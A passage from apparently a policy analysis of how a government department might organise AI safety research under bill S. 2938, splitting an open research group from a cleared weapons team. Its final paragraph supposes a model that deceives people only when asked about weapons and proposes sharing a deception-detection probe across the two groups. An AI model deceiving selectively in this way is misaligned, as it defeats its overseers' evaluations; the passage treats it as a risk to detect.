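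The weapons program would also lose some flexibility. Limits on borrowing staff would be a nuisance in a real emergency, and whoever writes the charter would have to accept that a manager might break the 90-day rule for a good reason.

Some of the drawbacks are avoidable. If S. 2938 became law, the department would hold companies' private model weights, and an open campus would be a bad place to keep them. But the department could keep the weights in a locked building and still publish most of what researchers learn from them.

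The most practical arrangement is probably an open group for general safety research and a small team with security clearances for weapons questions. Both groups could miss some problems, such as a model that deceives people only when they ask about weapons. The open group would never ask about weapons, and the cleared team might test the model's nuclear knowledge without looking for deception. The open group could reduce this risk by giving the cleared team its probe for detecting deception. The cleared team could then run the probe on classified questions and, if a reviewer approved, report back only whether it had worked.
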